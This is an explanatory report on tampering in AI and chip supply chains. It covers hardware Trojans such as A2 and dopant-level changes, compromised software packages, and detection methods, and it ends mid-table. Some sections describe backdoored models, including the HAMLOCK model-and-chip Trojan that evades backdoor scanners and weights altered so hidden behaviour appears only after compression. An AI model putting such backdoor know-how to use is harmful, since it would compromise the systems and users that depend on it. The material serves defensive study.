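# Tampering in AI and semiconductor supply chains: threats, detection, remediation and standards

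## The AI supply chain and what counts as tampering

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that make, assemble and deliver the parts of an AI system. It includes chip designers, chip factories, server manufacturers, data centre operators, and suppliers of software, training data and finished models. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to any part of the system before or during its delivery to the user. Buyers worry about tampering because they make almost none of the parts themselves and can inspect few of them closely.

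In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 for relationships around 36 model providers. They found about 9,700 organisations, of which about 4,500 appeared at least three times. The true number is unknown, because private deals don't appear in public documents and a search that starts from model developers will find their partners more readily than the suppliers of a chip factory.

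### From circuit design to user

A bank might answer its customers' questions with a language model running on rented graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in such models. The companies that design these chips commonly license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. They use specialised software to turn a description of what the chip should do into a plan of its logic gates, and that plan into a layout of transistors and wires. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examines this process stage by stage. A licensed block could contain an undocumented function. Whoever controls the design software could add logic during the translation into gates, make the check that compares the gates with the original description pass when it should fail, or leave behind a test port that exposes the chip's internal state. The software also has its own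 suppliers, many of them open-source projects. Hashmat and colleagues count 717 possible attacks by this route, a list they derived by combining entry points, design stages and outcomes. They rate 60 as highly feasible and carried out three, all on open-source tools. The count is therefore no guide to how often such attacks have happened.

The designer then sends the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* names TSMC and Samsung as foundries. An attacker could intercept the file in transit, break into the foundry's file storage, or work at the foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single person with access to the files can swap a standard building block of the circuit for another from the same library, and the ordinary production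 process will carry the change into silicon. If the foundry as a whole acted in bad faith, it could alter the chip in almost any way.

Packaging, testing and the assembly of boards and servers come next. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung and uses contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for this work. NVIDIA says it reviews all its strategic suppliers against its security requirements and audits or reassesses them every one to three years. People at this step handle finished chips, so they are better placed to swap parts than to redesign them. They could fit a different or extra part, or divert surplus chips for sale elsewhere. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, lists counterfeits, overproduction and malicious circuits among the risks of outsourcing.

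Someone must also load the device's firmware, the low-level software that runs before or beneath the operating system. Because it starts first, altered firmware can hide from programs that start later. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which deals with small control chips, says such a change is most likely during programming, repair or refurbishment. Technicians routinely reprogram devices at these stages, so one more rewrite attracts no attention.

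In the data centre, technicians can open the servers and administrators can install software on them remotely. The bank's contract determines how much of this it can check. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry project, distinguishes three arrangements. A bank that runs its own machines has to verify the hardware itself. If it rents machines, the cloud company looks after the physical equipment and the bank looks after the operating system and everything that runs on it. If it buys a managed service, it can see very little below the interface.

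Training data is the most exposed part of the AI supply chain. Developers gather text from the web, buy it, and pay people to label it. Anyone who can publish a web page can put malicious text where a crawler will find it. Labellers can mislabel examples, and an employee with write access can alter the stored data or change the mix of trusted and untrusted sources used in training.

Software packages are ready-made pieces of code that programs load from public collections, and each package usually loads others. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together cover the path from data collection to a running service. These projects depend directly on 4,664 packages and on 11,508 in total, which contain about 392 million lines of code. Anyone who maintains one of these packages, or steals a maintainer's password, can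 change code that will run on users' machines. Early in 2026, attackers compromised a component in the build process of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials.

Training produces a model file, which holds the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), its settings and sometimes code. Different teams usually handle the first training, the later adjustment and the deployment, and they store the file in between. Anyone who can write to that storage can change the weights. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes another risk during conversion, when operators often compress a model to fit cheaper hardware. An attacker can prepare the model so that hidden behaviour appears only after compression. Finally, the bank adds filters, a link to its own documents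 and a chat window, which is the only part its customers see.

### Two ways of dividing the chain

There is no agreed list of these steps. Matthew Areno of Intel told a 2024 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the industry has no standard list even for chips alone. He uses seven steps: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning and deployment (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*).

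Two recent schemes for AI systems as a whole differ mainly in how deep into the supply chain they go. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, with support from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), has five layers. The Coalition for Secure AI's scheme has four dimensions and covers them twice, once for those who generate a model and once for those who integrate and use it.

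| Part of the chain | Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, boards, firmware | Hardware | Infrastructure, in passing |
| Data centres and cloud services | Compute infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| Training data | AI core | Data |
| Software packages | Compute infrastructure | Model, application and infrastructure |
| Model file | AI core | Model |
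| Software that serves the model | Deployment | Infrastructure |
| Interfaces and plug-ins | Integration and user interfaces | Application |

The LASR scheme is better for finding where a change could enter the supply chain, since it covers chip fabrication and lists firmware implants among the weaknesses. It also marks eleven "grey zones", such as open-source packages and outsourced labelling, where control is unclear. The coalition's paper hardly mentions chip making and treats hardware mostly as something to check on arrival. Its two passes are useful because the maker of a model can record where the data came from, while the buyer can only ask for that record.

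Both schemes cover risk in general, so they include bias, privacy leaks and outages as well as tampering. There is also little evidence on how well organisations know their own supply chains. In the LASR survey, 78 per cent of respondents reported limited or partial visibility, but that is about 14 of 18 people, all recruited around a workshop on the subject.

### What counts as tampering

NIST's glossary defines *tampering* as an "intentional but unauthorized act resulting in the modification of a system", its components, its intended behaviour or data. A change counts as supply-chain tampering if it was intentional, nobody with authority over the component approved it, and it was made before or during delivery. Each software update, replacement board or repaired server is a new delivery, so a machine can receive a tampered part years after its purchase.

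Other definitions are broader. Hashmat and colleagues quote one from NIST under which a supply chain attack is any occurrence in the chain that puts a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability at risk. This includes the theft of secrets and some shortages. Tampering concerns only integrity, meaning that a component is what its maker released, with no secret changes.

Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list five incidents as notable attacks on the AI supply chain, but not all of them are tampering. Two plainly are. In 2020, an update from the software company SolarWinds contained malicious code, and in 2022, a malicious package replaced a component of PyTorch, a framework for building models. A third, in 2025, counts as tampering if, as they describe, someone republished a login package with malicious files, though they also call it a vulnerability, which would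 suggest an unintentional defect. The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 was theft, since copies spread but the original was unchanged. The malware that hit TSMC in 2018 threatened the supply of chips, but they mention no altered chips.

An unintended firmware bug is not tampering, even if it does the same damage and an attacker later exploits it. But intent can be very hard to establish from the component alone, because a deliberately planted flaw may look exactly like a careless mistake. At the NIST workshop, Ankur Srivastava of the University of Maryland called for sound mathematical models to separate bugs from hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit. A Trojan usually has a trigger that waits for some condition and a payload that then acts.

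A genuine chip relabelled as a faster one is a counterfeit, a component sold as something it is not. Its circuit is just as the maker released it, although the relabelling could literally be called tampering with the label, since the seller altered the marking on purpose and without permission. Counterfeiting and tampering are best kept separate because different tests find them. Comparing the relabelled chip's circuit with its design would reveal nothing, but a speed test might expose it. If the seller also rewrites the chip's firmware so that it reports the wrong model, the chip has been tampered with in the full sense.

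A hostile program can disturb the memory of a running graphics processor and flip bits in the model weights stored there. This attack fits NIST's wide definition of tampering because it is deliberate and unauthorised, but it is not supply-chain tampering, since every part arrived intact and the attack began afterwards.

Integrity is usually defined by what the maker authorised, so a remote-control function that the company approved and built into a chip does not count as tampering. The chip is exactly what its maker released and will pass every integrity check, though the buyer may not know about the function and would object to it. That leaves hidden controls to purchasing rules and to judgements about whom to buy from. If a single engineer added the function without the company's approval, it is tampering. The same reasoning applies to hosted models. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a provider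 can decide on its own to replace the model behind its interface. Customers may then get different answers, but this is not tampering under the same definition.

### Who would do it

Security planners usually consider threats from states, criminals and insiders. A state mostly wants intelligence, or the means to disable an opponent's equipment in a crisis. Patience helps with both aims, and a state can also pressure companies in its own territory. The US and British governments blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds operation, which secretly opened thousands of networks to intrusion.

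Criminals want money quickly, so they tend to favour tampering with software packages and selling counterfeit chips over inserting malicious circuits, which take months to reach a customer. Stolen cloud credentials, like those the LiteLLM release collected, are quick to use or sell, and relabelling a chip lets criminals sell it at a higher price.

The term "insider" describes a person's position more than their motive. An engineer with access to layout files may act out of a grudge, for pay or for a government, and in each case the access makes the attack easy. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that privileged staff could alter a stored model and leave few traces. It also mentions authors and artists who fit none of these types and publish misleading material to spoil models that train on their work without consent.

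AI gives supply-chain attackers some new aims. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that attackers may now care less about spreading through a network than about the model's output. Attackers might make the model less accurate, slow it down, or flood its operators with false alarms.

### Checking whether a component has changed

The basic tool for detecting changes to a file is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. The maker publishes the hash, the user recomputes it after downloading, and a mismatch means the two files differ. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature deals with this because the maker computes it with a secret key and anyone can check it with the matching public key, so it shows who approved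 the file and that the file has not changed since.

A valid signature shows only that a file has not changed since it was signed. The SolarWinds attackers put their code into the update before the company signed it, so the signature was valid. For a trained model, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the developer released. Repeating a training run does not give identical weights, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, the hash is no evidence that the developer trained the model as the accompanying papers describe.

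A chip has no hash to check, so inspectors need a golden reference, which is a chip, layout or file that they know to be good and can compare with others. In the inspections that Dorschel and colleagues study, analysts photograph the chip under an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout sent to the foundry. This method assumes that the layout was clean. A change introduced through the design software would appear in both the chip and the layout, so the comparison would not reveal it.

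### Prevention, detection and remediation

Prevention stops an unauthorised change from reaching the user, detection finds one that got through, and remediation removes the change and its effects. Prevention and detection matter more when remediation is less effective.

Prevention, detection and removal work fairly well for tampered software packages. In December 2022, a malicious PyTorch component used the same name as a genuine one, torchtriton, and the standard installer preferred the copy in the public package index to the developers' own. Users could have prevented this by pinning the exact version and hash of every package, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. Comparing the malicious package with the genuine one was enough to detect it. Removing it takes a command or two, and a clean copy can be running minutes later. But the package sent user names, system settings and personal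 files to the attackers, as Smith and Ingram recount, so even after removing it, victims needed to replace any passwords or keys in that data.

An attacker could tamper with a processor by swapping one building block in its layout. The designer can try to prevent this by guarding the layout file and checking it on arrival. Detection is hard because inspectors must grind or etch the chip away to get the sharpest images. They can therefore examine only a few samples, and the chips that end up in servers go uninspected. Dorschel and colleagues state that no one can patch or remove such a modification after fabrication. An owner may be able to switch off the affected function or work around it in software, but the altered circuit stays in the machine until the chip is removed, and a clean replacement requires a corrected layout and a new production run. Rekhi and colleagues report that participants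 at the NIST workshop saw a standing tension between hardware and software security because their repair costs differ vastly. Nearly all protection against circuit tampering therefore has to come before the chip is installed.

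## Malicious circuits added during chip design and manufacture

A hardware Trojan has a trigger that sets off a harmful payload. The trigger can be a rare input, a counter that reaches a set value, a sensor reading or a radio signal, according to *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's Agency for Innovation in Cybersecurity. The payload might leak a secret key, stop the chip, shorten its life or change its results.

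Some Trojans have no trigger. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes an early design that added 100 logic gates to an encryption circuit so that its power consumption slowly revealed the key. It ran all the time, which made it easier to find, and the attacker had to be next to the device to measure the power. A trigger keeps a Trojan inactive during testing but takes up space on the chip. A more elaborate trigger is less likely to be set off by accident in a test, but it adds more circuitry for an inspector to see.

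The attacker also has to understand the chip. A gate that inverts a random wire is easy to add, but it may be useless or cause a fault that shows up in the first test. To make a radar's processor stop when it receives a chosen sequence of instructions, the attacker must know which processor it is and that the chip is going into a radar, and must find the part that decodes instructions.

### Where a Trojan can enter

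As a chip design goes from readable code to a list of gates and then to a layout, names and structure disappear, so an attacker who first gets access at a later stage has to work out what each part does.

Sisejkovic and colleagues score the insertion points for effort and impact. Effort is κ/τ, where κ is the amount of reverse engineering needed, from 1 for readable code to 5 for a finished device. The value of τ is 1 on the designer's own premises and 2 at an outside company, where an attacker can work with less supervision. Impact is τ × δ, where δ is 2 if the attacker can change the design directly and 1 otherwise. The scores are judgements and don't account for how many people an attack needs. The minimum numbers of people in the table follow from who holds the design at each step.

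| Where the Trojan enters | What the attacker must know | Fewest people | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in circuit block | How customers will connect and use the block | One engineer at the supplier | 1 | 1 |
| Design software that produces the gate list | How to recognise a target automatically in an unseen design | One programmer or intruder at the toolmaker | 2 | 2 |
| The designer's own staff | Little beyond their normal work | One engineer | 1 | 2 |
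| Outside design house | The readable design and its purpose | One engineer | 0.5 | 4 |
| Layout file in storage or transit | Which cells or wires matter | One person who can overwrite the file | No separate score | No separate score |
| Masks and foundry | Which cells or wires matter, and the factory's layout rules | One person with access to the layout data | 1.5 | 4 |
| Packaging | What the added part should do or receive | One, or two if it serves a circuit planted earlier | 2 | 2 |

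The supplier of a bought-in block doesn't need to reverse-engineer anything, but its Trojan can act only through the connections the customer gives the block. Altered design software has access to the whole chip, but nobody is present to pick a target, so the attacker must automate the choice. This is less of an obstacle than it was. Sisejkovic and colleagues cite a study in which researchers inserted Trojans automatically with standard design tools. The formula probably understates the impact of altered design software, because it scores one chip at a time and many companies may use the same tool.

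An outside design house receives readable code and returns a finished layout. It gets the lowest effort score and the highest impact score because one of its engineers can edit the code directly and the client may never inspect the layout closely.

An attacker at the foundry has only the chip's layout to work from. In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) describe three steps for adding a circuit at this stage: finding empty space for it, attaching a wire to a security-critical part of the chip, and connecting the pieces. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) rates the first two as the hardest. Layouts do have empty space, because designers fill only about 60 to 80 per cent of the area with cells to leave room for wiring. The attacker's time is limited by the customer's delivery date, which Trippel and colleagues assume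 rules out redesigning the layout from scratch.

Masks are the stencils a foundry uses to print each layer of a chip. Some foundries have an outside company make them, which gives more people access to the layout. A changed mask affects every chip printed from it, so an attacker cannot easily confine the Trojan to one customer's order.

A worker can still add a component or an antenna when the chip is packaged. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a plot in which an employee of the chip's owner reveals that a processor is meant for an aircraft, and the design house adds a circuit that stops the processor when it receives a radio signal. The packaging company then fits the antenna, and someone at the aircraft maker installs the chip. They think such a plot might be more likely than a lone attack because each person has a simpler job. However, each extra participant could also reveal the plot,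 and they give no example of one that happened.

### Breaking into a design house or a factory

Outsiders can get at the same files by hacking. In a conference talk summarised by SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, Daniel O'Loughlin of the chip designer Qualcomm listed poorly secured supplier networks, insecure file transfers and compromised engineering workstations among the ways that designs leak. An intruder who copies a layout can study it, but to change the chip they have to replace the original file with an altered one before the factory makes its masks.

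An intrusion can also do great damage without altering a chip's design. On 3 August 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's computer systems and production tools in Taiwan. TSMC (2018) announced two days later that about 80 per cent of the affected tools were working again and that it expected full recovery the next day. TSMC explained in its annual report that staff had installed a new machine without knowing that it contained malicious software, and that the firewalls failed to stop the software from spreading. The stoppage delayed shipments and cost the company NT$2,596 million (US$85 million). According to Fortune (2018), no virus had brought down a TSMC plant before.

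TSMC said that the virus did not compromise the integrity of its data. This claim is plausible, because someone planting a Trojan would need production to carry on as usual, and a virus that spreads indiscriminately and halts machines draws attention at once. The malware's route is still worrying, because it arrived inside equipment from a supplier. TSMC has since introduced an automated system that prevents staff from installing unprotected tools.

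### Three families of Trojan

The most obvious method is to add logic. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes an early example, in which King and colleagues modified a processor's design so that one specially made network message gave the sender complete control of the machine. Adding logic is fairly easy for someone who can edit the design code. It is harder for a foundry, which would have to fit the extra gates into a finished layout, and microscope images show added transistors and metal wires very reliably.

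Becker and colleagues designed a malicious modification that adds no circuitry to the chip. Manufacturers make transistors by treating small areas of silicon with other elements, called dopants, which give each area a positive or negative type. If a foundry swaps the type in part of a gate, the gate's output sticks at 0 or 1, but the wiring above it looks normal.

Becker and colleagues applied this method to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use this generator to create secret keys. It computes each 128-bit output from two 128-bit registers. Becker and colleagues fixed one register completely and all but *n* bits of the other, so an attacker who knows the fixed values has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try. With *n* = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which a computer can try quickly, whereas trying 2¹²⁸ is infeasible.

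Becker (2013) reported in conference slides that the weakened generator still passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness. It also passed the chip's built-in self-test, which feeds in a fixed input and compares a checksum of the result with a stored value. The altered circuit passed because its wrong result had the same checksum as the correct result.

Changes to existing cells have two weaknesses. Yang and colleagues report that other researchers later made the doping changes visible by removing more layers of the chip, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the metal layers. The attacker can also use only the circuits already there, which leaves little room for a trigger. Without a trigger, a Trojan is always active and easier to catch in testing, although a well-chosen one can pass the standard tests, as the random number generator example shows. The cell swaps that Dorschel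 and colleagues study are the same type of attack.

A2, the design by Yang and colleagues, has an elaborate trigger and takes up almost no space. The trigger is analogue, meaning that it depends on a gradually changing voltage where digital logic would count in zeros and ones. Its main part is a capacitor, which stores charge, connected to a wire that rarely changes value in ordinary programs. Each time the wire switches, a smaller capacitor passes some charge to the main one and raises its voltage by

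ΔV = C_unit × (V_DD − V₀) / (C_unit + C_main)

where C_unit and C_main are the sizes of the small and main capacitors, V_DD is the supply voltage and V₀ is the main capacitor's voltage before the step. Charge also leaks away all the time. Occasional switching therefore has no lasting effect, but a program that switches the wire rapidly fills the capacitor. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the payload changes a single stored bit, the one that tells the processor whether the running program has full privileges. An attacker with an ordinary user account could then take over the machine. If the switching stops, the trigger resets itself within microseconds and leaves little to find.

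Yang and colleagues had a chip made with A2 inside a simple open-source processor. The attack succeeded on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. The smaller version of the trigger needed an average of 7.4 switches at 120 MHz, and five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off. The analogue trigger was about the size of one cell, whereas a digital circuit with the same function needed 91. The Trojan took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area and was estimated to use at most 0.5 microwatts, compared with 16 to 24 milliwatts for the processor when running programs.

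A2 is also hard to find by simulation, because digital simulators do not model leaking charge and analogue simulators are too slow to run a whole processor for thousands of cycles. The researchers knew which wire was which because they had synthesised the processor themselves, whereas a foundry would have only the layout and would first have to turn it back into a list of gates. The researchers expect existing tools could do this. They also showed that test programs that make the target bit change at known moments can identify it in a gate list without meaningful names. They expect the attack to be easier on the far more complex processors in ordinary computers, but did not test this. Trippel and colleagues have since proposed guard wires around the most sensitive connections, so that nobody can attach a wire there without leaving evidence. In their evaluation, this stopped A2 with an overhead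 of about 1 per cent.

*SenTrojan* (2026) describes Trojans in analogue sensors that are triggered by a crafted physical signal, so the attacker does not need to run a program on the victim's machine.

### A Trojan split between a model and a chip

In an AI system, an attacker can also keep the circuit small by having the model do most of the trigger recognition. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with image classifiers. Suppose a company hires a manufacturer to build a chip for its model that recognises traffic signs. The manufacturer slightly alters the model's weights and adds two small circuits to the chip. The company may have trained the model itself or downloaded one that an attacker had already altered.

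Amgain and colleagues adjust the weights of one to three of the model's neurons, the units that each combine many inputs into one number, called an activation. These neurons then give unusually high activations when a three-by-three-pixel patch appears in the picture. The model still names the sign correctly, because the later layers hardly depend on these neurons.

The first added circuit is the trigger. The models store each activation as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size) and 23 for the remaining digits. For a single neuron, checking the sign bit can be enough. With three neurons, the circuit compares each exponent with a threshold and activates only if all three exceed it. The payload circuit then adds to the exponent of one of the model's output scores. Each step up in the exponent doubles the number, so the score for the attacker's chosen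 answer easily exceeds the score for the right one.

The table shows how often the system assigned pictures with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. Where there are two figures, they are for the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The results for digits are for a smaller network, LeNet.

| Pictures | Model alone | With the Trojan, one neuron | With the Trojan, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
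| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.0% / 0.2% | 100% / 100% | 96.8% / 97.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.5% / 0.6% | 100% / 100% | 93.6% / 96.0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0.1% / 0.1% | 100% / 100% | 93.0% / 97.0% |

On clean pictures, the changes to the weights cost less than three percentage points of accuracy in every case.

The first column shows why scanners of the model find nothing. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for a small pattern that makes a model change its answer. In this model the patch changes no answers, so there is no such pattern. MNTD examines the weights for statistical oddities, and a few altered neurons are too few to stand out. Both scanners had a detection rate of zero. Two methods that try to pick out suspicious pictures did no better than chance, although they easily caught a backdoor entirely in the weights. After further training, the single-neuron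 attack still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked about nine times in ten or better. The model already labels the doctored pictures correctly, so there are no errors for retraining on them to correct.

Amgain and colleagues also ran two tests on the complete system while the Trojan was active and the system was giving wrong answers. These tests also failed to detect the attack, with results mostly close to chance. But they missed the ordinary backdoor in nearly every case too, so the failure is due more to the weakness of the tests than to the split design.

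The evidence on hardware detection is much weaker. The two circuits add as little as 0.01 per cent to a chip's area and power, and Amgain and colleagues argue that tests could not distinguish additions this small from the normal variation between chips. They did not run any hardware tests, and their figures are estimates from design software, not measurements from a manufactured chip. The overhead also depends on the size of the accelerator. On the two smaller ones it was 0.05 to 0.10 per cent of the area, and on a very compact one the three-neuron version added 3.4 per cent to the power. Yang and colleagues cite an early method of comparing power measurements that could find Trojans as small as 0.01 per cent of a circuit, given trusted reference chips and simple logic. Accelerators are more complicated, but it is unclear whether HAMLOCK would escape detection on the smaller chips.

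Amgain and colleagues also consider the attack only for custom accelerators in small devices such as cameras and sensors, and they exclude commercial graphics processors. If an accelerator can run many different models, the attacker must also control the software that assigns neurons to circuits, so that the altered neurons run on the altered hardware. All the experiments used image classifiers with a fixed list of answers. They therefore provide little evidence about the bank in the earlier example, which runs a language model on rented graphics processors.

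### Have Trojans appeared outside laboratories?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added during a chip's design or manufacture. Becker and colleagues knew of no reported case in 2014, and Sisejkovic and colleagues still knew of none in January 2023. The latter mention unconfirmed speculation that a Trojan caused a Syrian radar system to fail to warn of an approaching air strike. O'Loughlin called Trojans a real and growing risk at the conference where he spoke about leaked designs, but SEMI's summary of his talk gives no example.

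The best-known claim concerns the ProASIC3, a programmable chip that Actel (later Microsemi) sold for military and other sensitive uses. In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods reported in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* that they had found a hidden function in the silicon itself. They had extracted the key that activates it, and anyone with that key could switch off the chip's security, reprogram the chip or damage it permanently.

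A draft of the paper became public by accident that May, and blogs took it to mean that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors into American chips. Schneier on Security used a more careful headline than most, *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies that the papers ever blamed China. But the same page reproduces an earlier letter to government officials, which describes the chip as made in China, says that the manufacturer inserted the backdoor and asks for more funding for the scanning technique.

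Skorobogatov also reports that Microsemi reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was a factory test interface. He still calls it a backdoor and says that only a redesigned chip can get rid of it. It can be both, since a secret way into a chip is dangerous whatever its purpose. But if the manufacturer built it in for testing, the chip left the factory as intended and nobody tampered with it. The case is good evidence that buyers can use a chip for years without knowing everything it does, but not that someone has inserted a Trojan.

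Later papers sometimes overlook this distinction. Amgain and colleagues cite the ProASIC3 as a documented silicon backdoor, along with a weakness in the secure start-up of Cisco equipment. The Cisco work they cite describes researchers defeating a protection, not finding a planted circuit. They do acknowledge that incidents involving AI accelerators have not been widely observed.

Laboratory examples are plentiful by comparison. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, wrote that the danger had been theoretical until A2. A2 proved that a malicious processor can work in silicon, but its creators inserted the Trojan themselves. North Dakota State University (NDSU, 2026) announced three new Trojans for a specialised type of chip, along with a mathematical check that found all of them across 28 designs. The same team built both the Trojans and the check, so the result doesn't show how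 well the check would detect Trojans designed by others.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that Trojans are absent. Thorough inspection destroys the chip, so few buyers do it, and a well-designed trigger would keep the Trojan inactive during other tests. Sisejkovic and colleagues also doubt that a company that found an infected chip would announce it, since the news could ruin its business. But if Trojans were common and crudely made, some would probably have come to light by now, through failures or the occasional inspection.

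### Would an attacker bother?

Sceptics can argue that attackers have easier ways to do the same harm. Someone who steals a password will know within days whether it works, but a hardware Trojan is slow to reach its victim. Its designer cannot correct mistakes once the chips are made, and may not know which customers will receive them. If one buyer discovers the Trojan, every chip with the same layout becomes evidence, and only a few people will have had access to the design files.

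Yang and colleagues argue in their conference slides that as software becomes more secure, attackers have to move to lower layers. They say attackers have already moved from the operating system to the software beneath it and the code that starts the machine, and that hardware comes next. Unlike a stolen password, a hardware Trojan survives when the owner reinstalls all the software, and it can work inside a system with no internet connection. *LATENT* (2025), which uses language models to help insert Trojans into analogue circuits, suggests that attackers may also need less skill than before.

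The reply is convincing for a small number of targets. A state that wants to disable an enemy's radar, or to read messages that depend on one kind of encryption chip, may find the software well defended and be able to wait. The reply is much less convincing for an ordinary company's AI servers, as long as an attacker can get in through stolen credentials or a bad update. Such a company is more likely to receive a Trojan meant for someone else, because it bought the same chip as the intended target.

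## Inspecting chips for malicious circuits

An inspector can look for a hardware Trojan in the design files before manufacture or in the finished chip. Checks of the design cannot find a Trojan that the foundry adds later, as Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *TroLLoc* (2024). Most checks of the finished chip compare it with the design or with other chips.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | Does the chip survive? |
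|---|---|---|---|
| Design review and formal checking | The design with rules about what it may do | Readable code or a gate list, and someone to write the rules | No chip exists yet |
| Logic testing | The chip's outputs with the expected ones | An input that sets off the trigger | Yes |
| Power and timing fingerprints | Electrical behaviour with that of other chips | Usually a golden reference | Yes |
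| Magnetic imaging | A map of the chip's currents with maps of other chips | A diamond sensor very close to the silicon | Yes, but the main test opened the package |
| Electron-microscope imaging | Cells in the silicon with cells in the layout file | A clean layout file and days of laboratory work | No |
| Inspection during production | Each printed layer with the design | The foundry's cooperation | Yes |

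### Checking the design

A reviewer reads the design code for logic that serves no stated purpose. In formal checking, an engineer also writes a rule, such as that a status light must never depend on the secret key, and a program looks for a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule and reports any it finds. If the program proves that no such sequence exists, the rule holds for every possible input, which ordinary testing cannot establish.

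Formal methods are difficult to apply to large circuits because each additional stored bit can double the number of states a circuit can be in. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) identifies this growth as the main limit of formal methods. Engineers therefore often check only a fixed number of steps and miss any trigger that counts for longer. The check also covers only the rules that someone thought to write.

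### Testing the finished chip

In logic testing, a machine feeds inputs to the chip and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Factories already do this to find manufacturing defects, but Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2024) note in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that these tests are little help in finding an extra function that rarely runs. If a Trojan waits for three particular bytes in a row, random input will produce them about once in 17 million tries, so a tester that supplies 100 million bytes a second would set it off almost at once. With an eight-byte trigger, the average wait would be nearly 6,000 years.

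Fingerprinting can detect a Trojan even when it is idle, because the Trojan may still draw a little current or slow a signal slightly. Testers measure the chip's power use, radiation or delays and compare them with those of a golden reference, a chip known to be clean. Normal variation between chips can hide a small Trojan, and a buyer who suspects the foundry itself may have no clean chip to use as a reference. In that case, testers can measure a few chips, inspect them destructively to confirm that they are clean, and use the saved measurements as the reference.

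Logic tests work best on simple triggers and fingerprints on large ones. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* warns that even using both leaves a gap, because the analogue Trojan A2 is small and very unlikely to go off by accident.

A more sensitive instrument might narrow the gap. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, laid a thin diamond on an opened chip. Tiny defects in the diamond glow red under green laser light, and the glow reveals the magnetic field created by the currents below. In one to five minutes, this method produces a map about 3.7 millimetres across, with pixels of about 6 micrometres, whereas a power measurement gives one total for the whole chip. A neural network reduced each map to a few numbers, and a second program used them to sort the maps into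 groups without knowing which chips had Trojans.

The method found Trojans whose triggers made up as little as 0.5 per cent of the circuit's logic. That is impressive for a measurement from outside the silicon, but A2 took up a much smaller share of its chip, and Ashok and colleagues excluded analogue and doping Trojans. They also used programmable chips loaded with clean and altered circuits, and had not yet tried the method on Trojans manufactured into the silicon. Sorting also works only if the batch contains both clean and altered chips, because chips that all had the same Trojan would form a single group.

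### Photographing the silicon

The most direct check is to photograph the circuit and compare it with the layout file. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean smaller features.

Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Because it was too late to put Trojans into the silicon, Moos altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He made ten changes per chip. In four places, the altered file showed filler where the chip had a working logic cell, as if someone had added the cell at the factory. In the other six, it showed the wrong kind of logic cell, as if someone had swapped the cell.

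His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing where they were. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and took thousands of electron-microscope images of the lowest layer. They then lined up the images with the file. Logic cells contain vias, small vertical contacts that show up as bright dots, so a program looked for vias wherever the file showed filler. It compared each remaining cell with a reference image of the same type.

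| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
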